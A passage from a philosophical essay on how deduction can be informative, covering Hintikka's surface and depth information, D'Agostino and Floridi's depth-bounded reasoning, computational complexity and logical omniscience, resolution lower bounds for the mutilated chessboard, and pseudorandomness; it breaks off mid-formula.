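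Hintikka preferred a version that applies to the whole proof. A proof is synthetic in this sense only if some line between the premise and the conclusion has a higher degree than either of them. De Morgan's inference is analytic, because no line above has a degree greater than 2, which is also the degree of the conclusion. This agrees with Peirce's distinction, because a corollarial proof may use anything mentioned in the conclusion, which here includes both heads and animals. Euclid's parallel, by contrast, is mentioned in neither the premise nor the conclusion.

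Hintikka had a further reason for his preference. We can reverse De Morgan's inference and argue that if some head of a horse is not the head of an animal, then not all horses are animals. This premise involves two individuals, so comparing premise with conclusion makes the reversed argument analytic and the original synthetic. Hintikka thought it odd to classify such closely related arguments differently. But the difference seems real, because the reversed premise gives us both a head and a horse, while the original gives us only horses and we have to bring in the head ourselves.

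### Descriptions of limited depth

Hintikka also wanted to measure the information that a deduction provides. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had started from descriptions of complete worlds, but Hintikka used descriptions of limited depth, which he called constituents. Sagüillo (2014) explains in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction* that a constituent describes a kind of possible world rather than a particular one. It is as specific as a description can be with a given vocabulary and a given number of nested quantifiers.

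The simplest constituents have a depth of 1. If our vocabulary consists of "horse" and "animal", a thing can be of four kinds: both, only a horse, only an animal, or neither. A constituent lists the kinds that exist and adds that there are no others. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, or 15 if we assume that something exists. "All horses are animals" excludes every list that includes "only a horse", which leaves 7. Each of the 15 lists describes a possible world, because we can imagine a world with one thing of each listed kind and nothing else.

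Adding relations greatly increases the number of constituents. Suppose our only vocabulary is the relation "admires". At a depth of 2, we describe each person x by whether x admires herself and by how the people in her world stand to her. For each person y, we record three yes-or-no facts: whether y admires herself, whether x admires y, and whether y admires x. This gives 2³ = 8 ways in which someone may stand to x, and any selection of the eight may be present. There are 2⁸ = 256 selections, which we double to allow for whether x admires herself, giving 512 kinds of person. A constituent specifies which of the 512 kinds exist, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to do this, a number with 155 digits.

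Many of these constituents do not describe possible worlds. Hintikka called some of them trivially inconsistent because a mechanical comparison of their parts will reveal a conflict. For example, a constituent in De Morgan's vocabulary might list no non-animal horses among the things that exist, but include a head that belongs to one. Every constituent of depth 2 that makes De Morgan's premise true and his conclusion false has this fault. If we discard the trivially inconsistent constituents, we can see at once that his conclusion follows.

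Other conflicts are less obvious. One example is the claim that someone admires everyone and someone is admired by nobody. Either half could be true alone, but they can't both be true, since the universal admirer would have to admire the person whom nobody admires. A constituent of depth 2 can list both people without an open conflict, because it records how others stand to each of them but not what kind of person each of those others is. A constituent of depth 3 has to include this detail, so the conflict becomes open when it lists someone whom nobody admires among the people the universal admirer admires.

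Going deeper replaces each constituent with a set of more detailed ones, just as "a red car" divides into "a red car with two doors", "a red car with four doors" and so on. Hintikka showed that if a constituent is inconsistent, then at some greater depth all the more detailed constituents that replace it are trivially inconsistent.

We cannot compute in advance how much deeper we have to go. Suppose a computable rule gave us the depth. Any sentence is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents, so we could test its consistency by expanding each constituent to that depth and checking the resulting constituents for trivial inconsistencies. The sentence would be consistent exactly when at least one of them passed, because any inconsistency would have shown up by then. We could then decide whether any first-order inference is valid by testing whether its premises are consistent with the denial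 of its conclusion. Church and Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every first-order inference, so there can be no such rule.

### Surface and depth information

Hintikka defined the surface information of a sentence by dividing probability, at each depth, among only the constituents that have not yet turned out to be trivially inconsistent. He then measured what the sentence excludes, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. Surface information is always computable because there are finitely many constituents at each depth and a mechanical test for trivial inconsistency.

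For example, suppose four constituents, A, B, C and D, pass the test at some depth and each has a probability of 1/4. The premise P is true in A and B, and the conclusion Q is true in A and C. Q does not appear to follow from P, because B makes P true and Q false. One level deeper, we find that every constituent that replaces B is trivially inconsistent. If we divide B's probability equally among A, C and D, each has 1/3.

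| Sentence | True in | Surface information before | Surface information after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A, B | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Q | A, C | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| If P, then Q | A, C, D | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |

P has gained 0.58 bits of surface information, and we can now see that Q is true wherever P is. The conditional "if P, then Q" was always a logical truth, but it carried some surface information while B seemed possible. In a passage Sagüillo quotes, Hintikka describes surface information as "only that part of the total information which the sentence gives us explicitly".

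Hintikka called the total depth information. It is the limit of surface information as depth increases. Since every inconsistent constituent is trivially inconsistent at some depth, only consistent ones keep any probability in the limit, and these describe genuine possibilities. Depth information is therefore much like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's semantic information. Deduction can't increase it, and nobody can compute it in general. We can work out the surface information at a depth of 3, 4 or 5, but we can never be sure that going deeper would leave it unchanged.

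This answers Hintikka's freshman. Deduction can increase a type of information that doesn't depend on anyone's inattention, since the constituents that survive at a given depth are the same for everybody. Undecidability also means that we could not eliminate the gain by always working at some very large depth. But not every deduction yields a gain. De Morgan's law yields none, because the constituents incompatible with it were trivially inconsistent from the beginning.

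### What the measure gets wrong

Hintikka had objected that measures of information are absurd if nobody can calculate them. His own measure is computable in principle, but with one relation and a depth of 2 there are already 2⁵¹² constituents. At a depth of 3, the number of kinds of person alone has more than ten billion digits. In his defence, he offered constituents to show that deduction can increase information in an objective sense, not as a practical way to reason. But a reasoner who could inspect them all would have little in common with the people whose discoveries Hintikka wanted to explain.

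Sagüillo objects to the distinction itself, because he thinks that speaking of "surface" and "depth" information wrongly suggests that there are two kinds. In his view, the premises already contain the conclusion's information, whether or not anyone has noticed, and a thinker who deduces the conclusion comes to know that the information was there. He agrees with Hintikka that the gain is more than psychological, but he describes it as a gain in knowledge.

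I think this is mostly a disagreement about words. Hintikka can accept that the premises exclude the same worlds throughout, which is why he says depth information does not grow. He still needs a name for the quantity that does grow, and Sagüillo's account gives no way to measure it. Sagüillo has a stronger point when he says mathematicians don't normally establish a result by surveying constituents. Even if surface information measures a real change, the number of bits gained may have little to do with what people learn from a particular proof.

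Depth is also a poor guide to how many individuals we have to consider. "Everything is F and everything is G" has a depth of 1, but the equivalent "for every x and every y, x is F and y is G" has a depth of 2. Depth can also be too low. "Something is F and something is G" has a depth of 1, but we have to allow for two individuals, since the thing that is F may not be the thing that is G.

In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese offer a measure meant to improve on Hintikka's. Roughly, they rewrite the premises with all the quantifiers at the front, using as few as possible, and count the different variables. A proof introduces a new individual if it needs more names than there are variables. For example, suppose everyone has a parent, and we want to prove that everyone has a grandparent. The premise has two variables, one for a person and one for a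 parent. We start with Ann, whose parent is Beth, and apply the premise again to Beth, whose parent is Carl. Carl is a third individual, so the proof is synthetic.

This proof is analytic under Hintikka's preferred test, because the conclusion, "everyone has a parent who has a parent", already has a degree of 3. His test treats the individuals in the conclusion as available to the reasoner before she has reached it. That is reasonable if she knows what she is trying to prove and only wants to check it, as a student does with an exercise, but less reasonable if she is working forward from the premises to see what follows. The choice between the tests depends partly on which of these activities we want to explain.

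The most damaging criticism is that Hintikka's measure applies to only some of the deductions that involve relations, and to none of the others. In propositional logic, and in first-order logic with only one-place predicates such as "is a horse", every constituent describes a genuine possibility. There are no hidden inconsistencies to discover, so no deduction increases surface information. Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson centred a detailed critique on this point in 2008, arguing that Hintikka had correctly identified a scandal but failed to resolve it. Sagüillo refers to this critique for the technical difficulties.

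Sequoiah-Grayson also objected to what the theory implies about meaning. Hintikka identified surface information with a sentence's meaning. If that is right, logically equivalent propositional sentences must have the same meaning, even if one is "p or not p" and the other is a tautology with 100 sentence letters that nobody has managed to check.

Hintikka could reply that he was defending Kant's view of mathematics, and that mathematical reasoning is full of relations. Kant's logic was little more than the theory of syllogisms, which are uninformative by this measure. Hintikka held that by mathematical arguments Kant mainly meant the kind of reasoning that first-order logic now covers. He could add that propositional logic is decidable, so a reasoner can always find out how much information she has. But when the truth table is too large to fill in, she is hardly better off than if the question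 were undecidable. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore look for the informative element of propositional reasoning in the temporary assumptions that some proofs require.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

Proofs outside the logic of relations may also need an idea that the problem does not mention, and this idea does not have to be a new individual. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an uncoloured 8 × 8 board leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares exactly?

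Counting squares doesn't rule out a covering, since 31 × 2 = 62. Someone who tries to find one will keep ending up with squares she can't cover, but there are too many arrangements for her to try them all. Now suppose she colours the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard. The two missing corners had the same colour, so there are 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, because adjacent squares differ in colour. Any 31 dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, so they can't cover this board.

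This is theorematic in Peirce's sense. The question is about squares and dominoes, and the answer is that no covering exists, so the colours appear only in the proof. Adding them is safe because we can colour any board this way without changing where dominoes fit. Instead of using colours, we could number the rows and columns and separate the squares whose two numbers have an even sum from those whose sum is odd.

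But the colouring only sorts the squares that were already there. It adds no squares, dominoes or other objects of the kind the problem is about. Hintikka's reading of Peirce therefore seems too narrow, at least if we count individuals in the obvious way. In the title of a 1985 paper, which Haaparanta lists, Kenneth Ketner accuses Hintikka of misunderstanding Peirce on theorematic reasoning. Peirce's own phrase, a "foreign idea", covers both Euclid's line and the colouring.

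A defender of Hintikka might answer that the set of white squares is an individual. This is true in set theory, and the proof would then introduce a new object. But we could describe the same puzzle without mentioning sets, so whether a proof introduces a new individual would depend on the language we chose.

We can even state the puzzle in propositional logic. There are 108 places on the board where a domino could go, so we can use 108 letters, each standing for "there is a domino here". The premises are that exactly one domino covers each of the 62 squares, and the task is to show that they can't all be true. On Hintikka's measure, this deduction yields no information at all, because it contains no quantifiers. A truth table for it would have 2¹⁰⁸ rows, while the colouring proof takes a few lines. (How long a proof must be if it does without the colouring is a question about the cost of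 computation.)

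## Proofs that need temporary assumptions

Hintikka objected to measures of information that nobody can calculate. D'Agostino and Floridi apply this objection to his own treatment of propositional logic, because they think a measure is just as absurd if nobody can calculate it in a feasible time. They claim that even propositional deduction can be informative, because some proofs require temporary assumptions that the premises do not contain.

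D'Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear out of nothing and quickly vanish. The reasoner assumes something, sees what follows, and drops the assumption before she states her conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi compare this with Euclid's proof that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them are equal. On a common reading, Euclid slides one triangle over the other. If the triangles are mirror images, he also has to lift one out of the plane and turn it over. Someone who lived in the plane would have to imagine a space outside it to see this fact about the figures inside it.

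### True, false or undetermined

An ordinary truth table shows when a sentence is true in a possible world, whether or not anyone knows it. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) instead explains the connectives in terms of the information a reasoner actually holds. A sentence counts as true if she has the information that it is true and can use it, false if she has the information that it is false, and undetermined otherwise.

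The usual rule for "or" fails on this reading. In a possible world, "p or q" is true only if p is true or q is. But a waiter with one soda and two customers knows that she ordered it or he did, without knowing which. D'Agostino's remedy, taken from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that when both parts of an "or" or "and" statement are undetermined, they do not settle the value of the whole. Suppose we glimpse a small animal and don't know whether it is a mouse, nor whether it is a chipmunk. We might still agree that it is one or the other, or we might be unsure even of that. We would deny that it is both a mouse and a chipmunk, but leave open whether it is a mouse and in the kitchen.

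| p | q | "p or q" | "p and q" | "if p then q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | undetermined | true | undetermined | undetermined |
| false | undetermined | undetermined | false | true |
| undetermined | true | true | undetermined | true |
| undetermined | false | undetermined | false | undetermined |
| undetermined | undetermined | true or undetermined | false or undetermined | true or undetermined |

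When p and q are each either true or false, the ordinary truth table applies. The new tables justify introduction rules, which specify when we may assert a sentence containing a connective, and elimination rules, which specify what we may infer from such a sentence.

| Connective | Introduction | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| or | From p, or from q, infer "p or q" | From "p or q" and "not p", infer q; from "p or q" and "not q", infer p |
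| and | From p and q, infer "p and q" | From "p and q", infer p, and infer q |
| if | From "not p", or from q, infer "if p then q" | From "if p then q" and p, infer q; from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p" |

Similar rules apply to denials. For example, the reasoner can infer "not q" from "not both p and q" and p. None of these rules requires her to suppose anything. Standard textbook systems have rules that do, such as the one that lets her prove "if p then q" by assuming p and deriving q.

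### Two short inferences

Suppose a reasoner holds "p or q" and "not p". If q were false or undetermined, "p or q" would be false or undetermined too, so q must be true. She can infer this in one step with the elimination rule for "or". D'Agostino and Floridi say that an inference has depth 0 if it needs only rules of this kind. They compare it to an easy move in sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one possibility for a cell. A depth-0 inference can still be long, and one of their examples takes eleven steps from seven premises.

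Now suppose she holds "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". Then r follows, since it is true in every world where the premises are true. But she can't apply any elimination rule. To use "p or q" she needs "not p" or "not q", and to use the conditionals she needs p, q or "not r", none of which she has. Introduction rules only give her longer sentences, such as "(p or q) or s".

No series of depth-0 steps, however roundabout, can get her to r. The last row of the table of values allows a reasoner to hold all three premises while p, q and r are all undetermined. Every depth-0 rule leads from sentences she holds to others she holds, and in this state she does not hold r.

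One further rule solves the problem. The reasoner may pick a sentence, suppose first that it is true and then that it is false, and keep any conclusion that she reaches both times. If one supposition leads to a contradiction, she can disregard that case. Here she can use r itself:

| Supposition | What the depth-0 rules give |
|---|---|
| r is true | r, with nothing more to do |
| r is false | "not p" and "not q" from the two conditionals, then q from "p or q" and "not p", which is a contradiction |

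D'Agostino and Floridi suppose p instead. If p is true, "if p then r" gives r. If p is false, "p or q" gives q, and "if q then r" gives r. Either way, r follows from one supposition with two cases, so the proof has depth 1. The conclusion is certain because the two cases cover every possible world. But in each case the reasoner has used information that her premises do not contain.

Neither Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures nor Hintikka's surface information can tell these two inferences apart.

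### What depth costs

An inference has depth k if it requires at most k nested suppositions. At depth 2, for example, a reasoner might suppose p and then have to consider separately the cases where q is true and where q is false before she can finish the case for p. Each depth allows some inferences that the one below it does not.

D'Agostino and Floridi's 2009 procedure decides whether a conclusion follows at depth 0 in time proportional to n², where n is the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. For depth k, they give a bound of n²ᵏ⁺². D'Agostino's 2015 version has a smaller bound, nᵏ⁺², provided that the reasoner only makes suppositions about the premises, the conclusion or sentences that are parts of them. It is also stricter, because making one supposition after another and keeping each result may increase the depth of a proof, whereas the 2009 version allows any number of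 these suppositions at the same depth.

Each new level multiplies the work by about 2n, because there are at most about n sentences to try and two cases for each. This roughly explains the exponent. On the later bound, doubling the length of a problem multiplies the time by 4 at depth 0, by 8 at depth 1 and by 4,096 at depth 10. The procedure runs in polynomial time at every fixed depth, but at depth 10 the bound for a problem with 1,000 symbols is proportional to 10³⁶.

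If we allow any depth, we get the whole of classical propositional logic. A problem with m letters never needs a depth of more than m, because the reasoner can suppose each letter true or false in turn, which amounts to filling in the truth table. The domino puzzle therefore needs a depth of at most 108. The difficulty comes from having to make suppositions inside other suppositions, not from the meanings of "and", "or" and "if", which take little work to apply however many premises there are.

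(The definition of depth doesn't rely on the conjecture that the whole of propositional logic has no fast procedure. If someone found one tomorrow, our second inference would still have depth 1.)

Contradictory premises also cause less trouble than they did for Carnap and Bar-Hillel. Take the premises "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". They can't all be true, but a reasoner at depth 0 can accept all four while leaving p and q undetermined, and she can't derive arbitrary conclusions from them. The contradiction appears at depth 1. If she supposes p, the last two premises give both q and "not q", and if she supposes "not p", the first two give the same contradiction.

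### New individuals as suppositions

This theory covers the propositional deductions that Hintikka's measure left out, but not deductions that depend on "every" and "some". D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2021), in *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic*, combine the two approaches. They imagine an urn of unknown individuals and a box of individuals the reasoner has already met. She holds that everything is F if she is ready to agree that a is F for any a she might draw from the urn or find in the box. She holds that something is F if she has the information that a search for such a thing would succeed.

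At depth 0, a reasoner may consider only as many individuals as she needs to understand the premises. We count individuals by counting variables, as in D'Agostino and Larese's measure. In the earlier proof that everyone has a grandparent because everyone has a parent, she may talk about Ann and Ann's parent Beth, but not yet about Beth's parent.

Under the new rules, she can introduce this third person by making a supposition. She first supposes that Beth has a parent, calls him Carl, and concludes that Ann has a grandparent. She then supposes that Beth has no parent, which contradicts the premise. The proof has depth 1. Hintikka's new individual now counts as virtual information, so depth, the number of nested suppositions, measures both the use of new individuals and reasoning by cases.

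One of their own examples needs both. Points on a page are joined by coloured arrows. Wherever a red arrow joins two points, two green arrows also join them through a third point, and every green arrow has a similar detour along two blue ones. If the point at the start of a blue arrow is inked, so is the point at its end. It follows that ink also spreads along red arrows. Suppose a is inked and a red arrow runs from a to b. The green detour passes through a point c, and the blue detours pass through d, between a and c, and e, between c and b. The ink then spreads from a to d, c, e and b. The premises use only four variables, so e has to be introduced by a supposition. That supposition is made inside the first one, that a is inked and has a red arrow to b, so the proof has depth 2.

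D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil state, without proof, that first-order inference is decidable at each fixed depth and that every valid first-order inference has some finite depth. If so, Church and Turing's result implies that no single depth is enough for all valid inferences and that, as with Hintikka's constituents, there is no computable rule for how deep to look. The 2021 paper leaves open whether there is a polynomial-time procedure at each depth. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines the meanings of the quantifiers, the levels of depth and the rules of proof.

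### Is depth 0 in the right place?

A critic could complain that the boundary is drawn to suit the theory, since reasoning by cases is also a familiar way of using "or" and so may belong to the word's basic meaning. If we added it to the depth-0 rules, our second inference would have depth 0.

D'Agostino and Floridi reply that their rules are the strongest introduction and elimination rules that never take the reasoner beyond the information she has. They also had good reason to want more than a fast system, because a rule that let us infer only the premises themselves would be very fast but wouldn't explain what "or" means.

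The boundary between inferences that need temporary assumptions and those that don't is still not completely fixed. D'Agostino and Floridi's introduction and elimination rules don't allow us to infer p from "p or p", although their 2009 account of the meaning of "or" requires this inference. They suggest adding a special rule or replacing "p or p" with p beforehand, and admit that neither solution is very elegant. On D'Agostino's 2015 tables, the inference does not have depth 0, because "p or p" may be true while p is undetermined.

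They also consider a broader definition, on which a conclusion has depth 0 if its denial leads to a contradiction by the depth-0 rules. Our second inference would then have depth 0, as the case where r is false shows. They reject this definition because it isn't transitive. p might follow from the premises, and q from p, without q following from the premises. But they accept that someone who doesn't require transitivity may prefer it, and D'Agostino's own 2015 system isn't transitive above depth 0.

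So the exact depth of an inference depends partly on the choice of system, but the need for something beyond the basic rules depends on it much less. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, any set of rules that we can apply exhaustively in polynomial time will miss some valid propositional inferences.

### Omniscience at depth k

A reasoner at depth k holds everything that follows at depth k. Even at depth 0, a reasoner who holds p also holds "p or s" for every sentence s, including sentences she has never thought of. If she holds the premises of the eleven-step deduction, she also holds its conclusion before taking the first step. D'Agostino and Floridi class such deductions as uninformative, although someone who worked through all eleven steps might well feel that she had learned something.

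D'Agostino recognises that people can miss even easy consequences of their assumptions, and that drawing those consequences takes resources, but he sets both points aside. His theory describes the information a reasoner can feasibly extract, not what she has extracted so far. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves the reasoner logically omniscient within her depth.

D'Agostino does answer a related objection. A critic he quotes argues that computational complexity cannot explain why someone fails to know the answer to a particular question, because it concerns infinite families of questions. He replies that depth is a property of individual proofs, and that the results about running time merely follow from it. This answers the critic, since we could assign a depth to our second inference without considering any others. But it doesn't account for a reasoner who has not yet taken a step at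 depth 0.

### Do people find deeper inferences harder?

D'Agostino suggests that deduction gets harder for both people and computers as it requires more virtual information. Solares-Rojas (2021) makes the same suggestion in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to some propositional logics*, which extends the approach to several non-classical logics. Both present it as an intuition. Sudoku gives it some support, since a puzzle is usually harder if we have to pencil in a guess and work out what follows from it.

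But depth can't be the only thing that makes an inference hard. "p or not p" has depth 1, because a reasoner with no premises has nothing to work on until she supposes something, yet hardly anyone finds it difficult. The second inference above is also fairly easy, and many people would have more trouble with the eleven-step deduction, which has depth 0. Depth also doesn't distinguish "if p then q, and p, so q" from "if p then q, and not q, so not p", although people in experiments generally make the first inference more reliably.

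D'Agostino and Floridi can answer part of this. They say that the contrast between tractable and intractable applies to infinite classes of problems, not single examples, so an easy proof at depth 1 is not a counterexample. They also say that some depth-0 problems look difficult at first but can be solved by a systematic procedure. These are good replies if depth measures how the computation a method requires grows, but they are less helpful if depth is supposed to predict which inferences people will get wrong. To test that prediction, psychologists would need to compare inferences with the same number of premises, letters and steps but different depths. The University of Milan's logic group, LUCI Lab (2026), held a workshop on depth-bounded reasoning in February 2026, and one of the projects behind it is called "The Cost of Reasoning: Theory and Experiments".

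## What it costs to compute a consequence

Depth measures how many assumptions a reasoner has to nest, but not how much calculation she has to do. On a simpler view, a consequence is new to a reasoner when computing it would take her a lot of work. She more or less has an answer already if she could work it out in a moment, but for practical purposes she doesn't have one that would take her a thousand years, even though it follows from what she knows.

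### Factoring 8051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90. But he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He began dividing too late and missed the problem.

By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, the answer carries no information. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail with the first 22 of them and succeed with the 23rd, which is 83. Someone who has been told the answer can check it with one multiplication, 83 × 97. The trick that Pomerance missed was to write

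8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Peirce would have called this an experiment on a diagram, since rewriting the number makes its factors visible. The same trick can be very slow for other numbers. Every odd number that isn't prime is a difference of two squares, but the squares are easy to find only when the number has two factors close together. For 8049, which is 3 × 2683, trial division finds the 3 at the second attempt. Someone searching for squares would start from 90² again and reach the answer, 1343² − 1340², at her 1,254th attempt. So the work needed to compute a consequence depends on which method the reasoner uses.

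### Finding and checking

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem, such as time, grow as the input gets longer. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a procedure can verify in polynomial time, however hard the certificate is to find. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a procedure that can solve a problem doesn't need a certificate. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP are not in P.

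Multiplying two numbers can be far easier than recovering them from their product. By the school method, multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 10,000 small steps. Recovering them by trial division could require trying divisors up to about 10¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but none that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. They have also badly underestimated what those methods could do. According to Pomerance, a *Scientific American* column in the 1970s gave an estimate that one 129-digit number would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years, and a team factored it in 1994.

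We can check a proof line by line in polynomial time, so the question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system is in NP. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about the importance of this question. A computer could in principle search all strings of n symbols, but for n = 1,000 the universe would run down before it finished. Gödel asked whether some machine could answer the question in time proportional to n or n². If so, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. One would pick an n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further.

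This proof-finding problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such a method exists if P = NP, though Church and Turing's theorem would still hold. If the method were also fast in practice, finding a proof would be little harder than reading it, and deduction would lose much of what now makes it informative.

### Aaronson on logical omniscience

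Aaronson argues that complexity theory helps with the problem of logical omniscience, and starts from an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance as 40² − 3². Far fewer could name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. If a person's knowledge is a stock of propositions, there is no good answer to whether someone who can do only the first knows the factors, because the same proposition would have to be both in the stock and missing from it.

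Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. He makes a similar point about the largest known prime, which in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Nobody would say that we know the first prime after that one, even though this description also picks out exactly one number and we could write a program that is certain to find it eventually. He thinks this is because we can quickly write out the digits of the first number, but have no comparably fast method that provably gives us the second.

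Being able to combine the methods they know does not make a reasoner omniscient. If I can compute two functions quickly, I can presumably feed the output of one into the other, but Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that there is a limit to what I can build this way. He started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allowed them to be combined, or repeated under restrictions that keep the results from growing too long. The functions that can be built by these rules are exactly those computable in polynomial time. So a reasoner could master all of them and still be unable to factor large numbers, if factoring is in fact hard.

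Aaronson acknowledges difficulties with this. A reasoner who already has every polynomial-time method can't learn a new one. He replies that she might carry out a method without realising what it computes, but accepts that this needs its own explanation. It is also unclear which range of questions a given question belongs to. Telling whether a large number is composite is generally hard, but anyone can see that 432,150 is, because it ends in 0. He says what matters is whether the reasoner has a fast method for some type of question and recognises that this question is of that type. This fits the contest well, since Pomerance knew how to factor a difference of squares but didn't notice that he was looking at one.

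D'Agostino's critic raised a more serious objection, that complexity theory deals with infinite families of questions. For any single question there is a program that just prints the answer. Perfect play on an n × n chessboard provably takes more than polynomial time. On the ordinary board it would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, and the theory counts any constant as polynomial. The theory therefore can't explain why someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't know whether White can force a win. Aaronson gives the usual reply, that the rate at which the number of steps grows has in practice been a good guide to how hard particular cases are, and that we may rely on it until we have evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable for large cases, but we can't use it to determine how hard 1591 is. He concludes that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving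 the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

We can measure the work individual proofs require, as D'Agostino did with depth, by fixing a set of rules and counting the steps in the shortest proof they allow. The count depends on the rules, sometimes greatly.

### The chessboard again

Many programs for automated reasoning use a method called resolution. They write every premise as a clause, which is a list of alternatives, and apply a single rule that infers "A or B" from "A or v" and "B or not v". To prove that some premises can't all be true, they derive the empty clause, which has no alternatives.

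Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution*, applied this to the chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They gave each square up to four letters, one for each direction a domino might extend from it. The clauses require exactly one of each square's letters to be true. They proved that if the board has sides of 2n squares and n is large enough, every resolution proof that dominoes can't cover it has length at least 2ᶜⁿ, where c is a fixed positive number. This confirmed a conjecture John McCarthy had made 35 years earlier. Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound, with √n in place of n, in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004).

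The proof by Dantchev and Riis treats resolution as a game. An Adversary claims to have covered the board with dominoes, and a Prover tries to expose a contradiction by asking whether there is a domino in a given place. She may forget earlier answers, but she must have a list that gives her next move for every set of answers she might be holding. At first the fault in the covering could be anywhere. Each answer shrinks the region that could contain it by at most a constant factor, so at some point that region takes up a moderate fraction of the board. To confine the fault to that region, she has to remember answers all along its border, whose length is proportional to n. The Adversary makes some of his choices at random, so any particular set of that many answers is exponentially unlikely to come up. A Prover who can always win therefore needs an exponentially long list. Since a short resolution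 proof would give her a short list, no such proof exists.

With the colouring, the proof takes the same few lines on a board of any size. Resolution can't introduce the colours, and it can count them only by going through cases. Aaronson describes the same weakness for the pigeonhole principle, the principle that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Programs that use resolution try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

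Other rules make the proof much shorter. Extended resolution lets a proof introduce new letters as abbreviations for combinations of old ones, and the length of a chessboard proof then need only grow polynomially. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) presents short proofs in another strong system, using an argument that differs from the colouring and is easier for a program to find. In *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), Bryant, Battleman and Heule let a program prove a lemma once and apply it wherever the same pattern occurs, as mathematicians do. They point out that machine proofs without lemmas often run to hundreds of millions of steps.

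These results quantify the effect of what Peirce called a foreign idea, which here is the new letters. Leaving them out can make a proof exponentially longer. But even with them, a short proof may still be hard to find. The solver in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) could introduce new letters, yet its most straightforward methods still produced chessboard proofs that grew exponentially.

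### Chance from a short seed

Cryptographers have a sharper way to describe what a limited reasoner is missing, which begins with Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

the average number of bits we learn when we find out the value. Now apply a deterministic function f, one that always gives the same output for the same input. It may send several inputs to the same output, but it never divides one input among several outputs. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, for example, while the fact that the result is odd or even has an entropy of 1 bit. In general,

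H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)).

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains when we know f(X). It can't be negative, so f(X) never has more entropy than X. By this measure computation creates no information, just as deduction creates none by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure.

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose that it turns 128 bits into a million. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output has at most 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited time could run through all the seeds and see whether any of them yields the string in question. The definition requires only that no polynomial-time test can do this sort of thing. For a seed of k bits and any such test D, the difference

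|Pr(D accepts the generator's output) − Pr(D accepts a truly random string)|

must shrink faster than 1/kᶜ for every fixed c. Equivalently, no polynomial-time procedure can look at the bits so far and predict the next one appreciably better than by guessing.

The later output of a pseudorandom generator can follow from what someone knows and still be out of her reach. With many generators, the first few hundred bits are enough to determine a 128-bit seed, so someone who knows the procedure and has seen those bits has premises from which all the later bits follow. But if she can't find the seed, she can predict the later bits no better than by tossing a coin.

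Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for nearly all randomly chosen inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but the converse may not hold, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in almost all other cases.

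### Learnable structure and apparent noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use these ideas to measure what an observer with limited time can find in a body of data. The observer describes the data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to each possible dataset and runs within a time limit T. The second is whatever she still has to specify once she has the program, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits for data X. She chooses the program P* that makes the expected total as small as possible:

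|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

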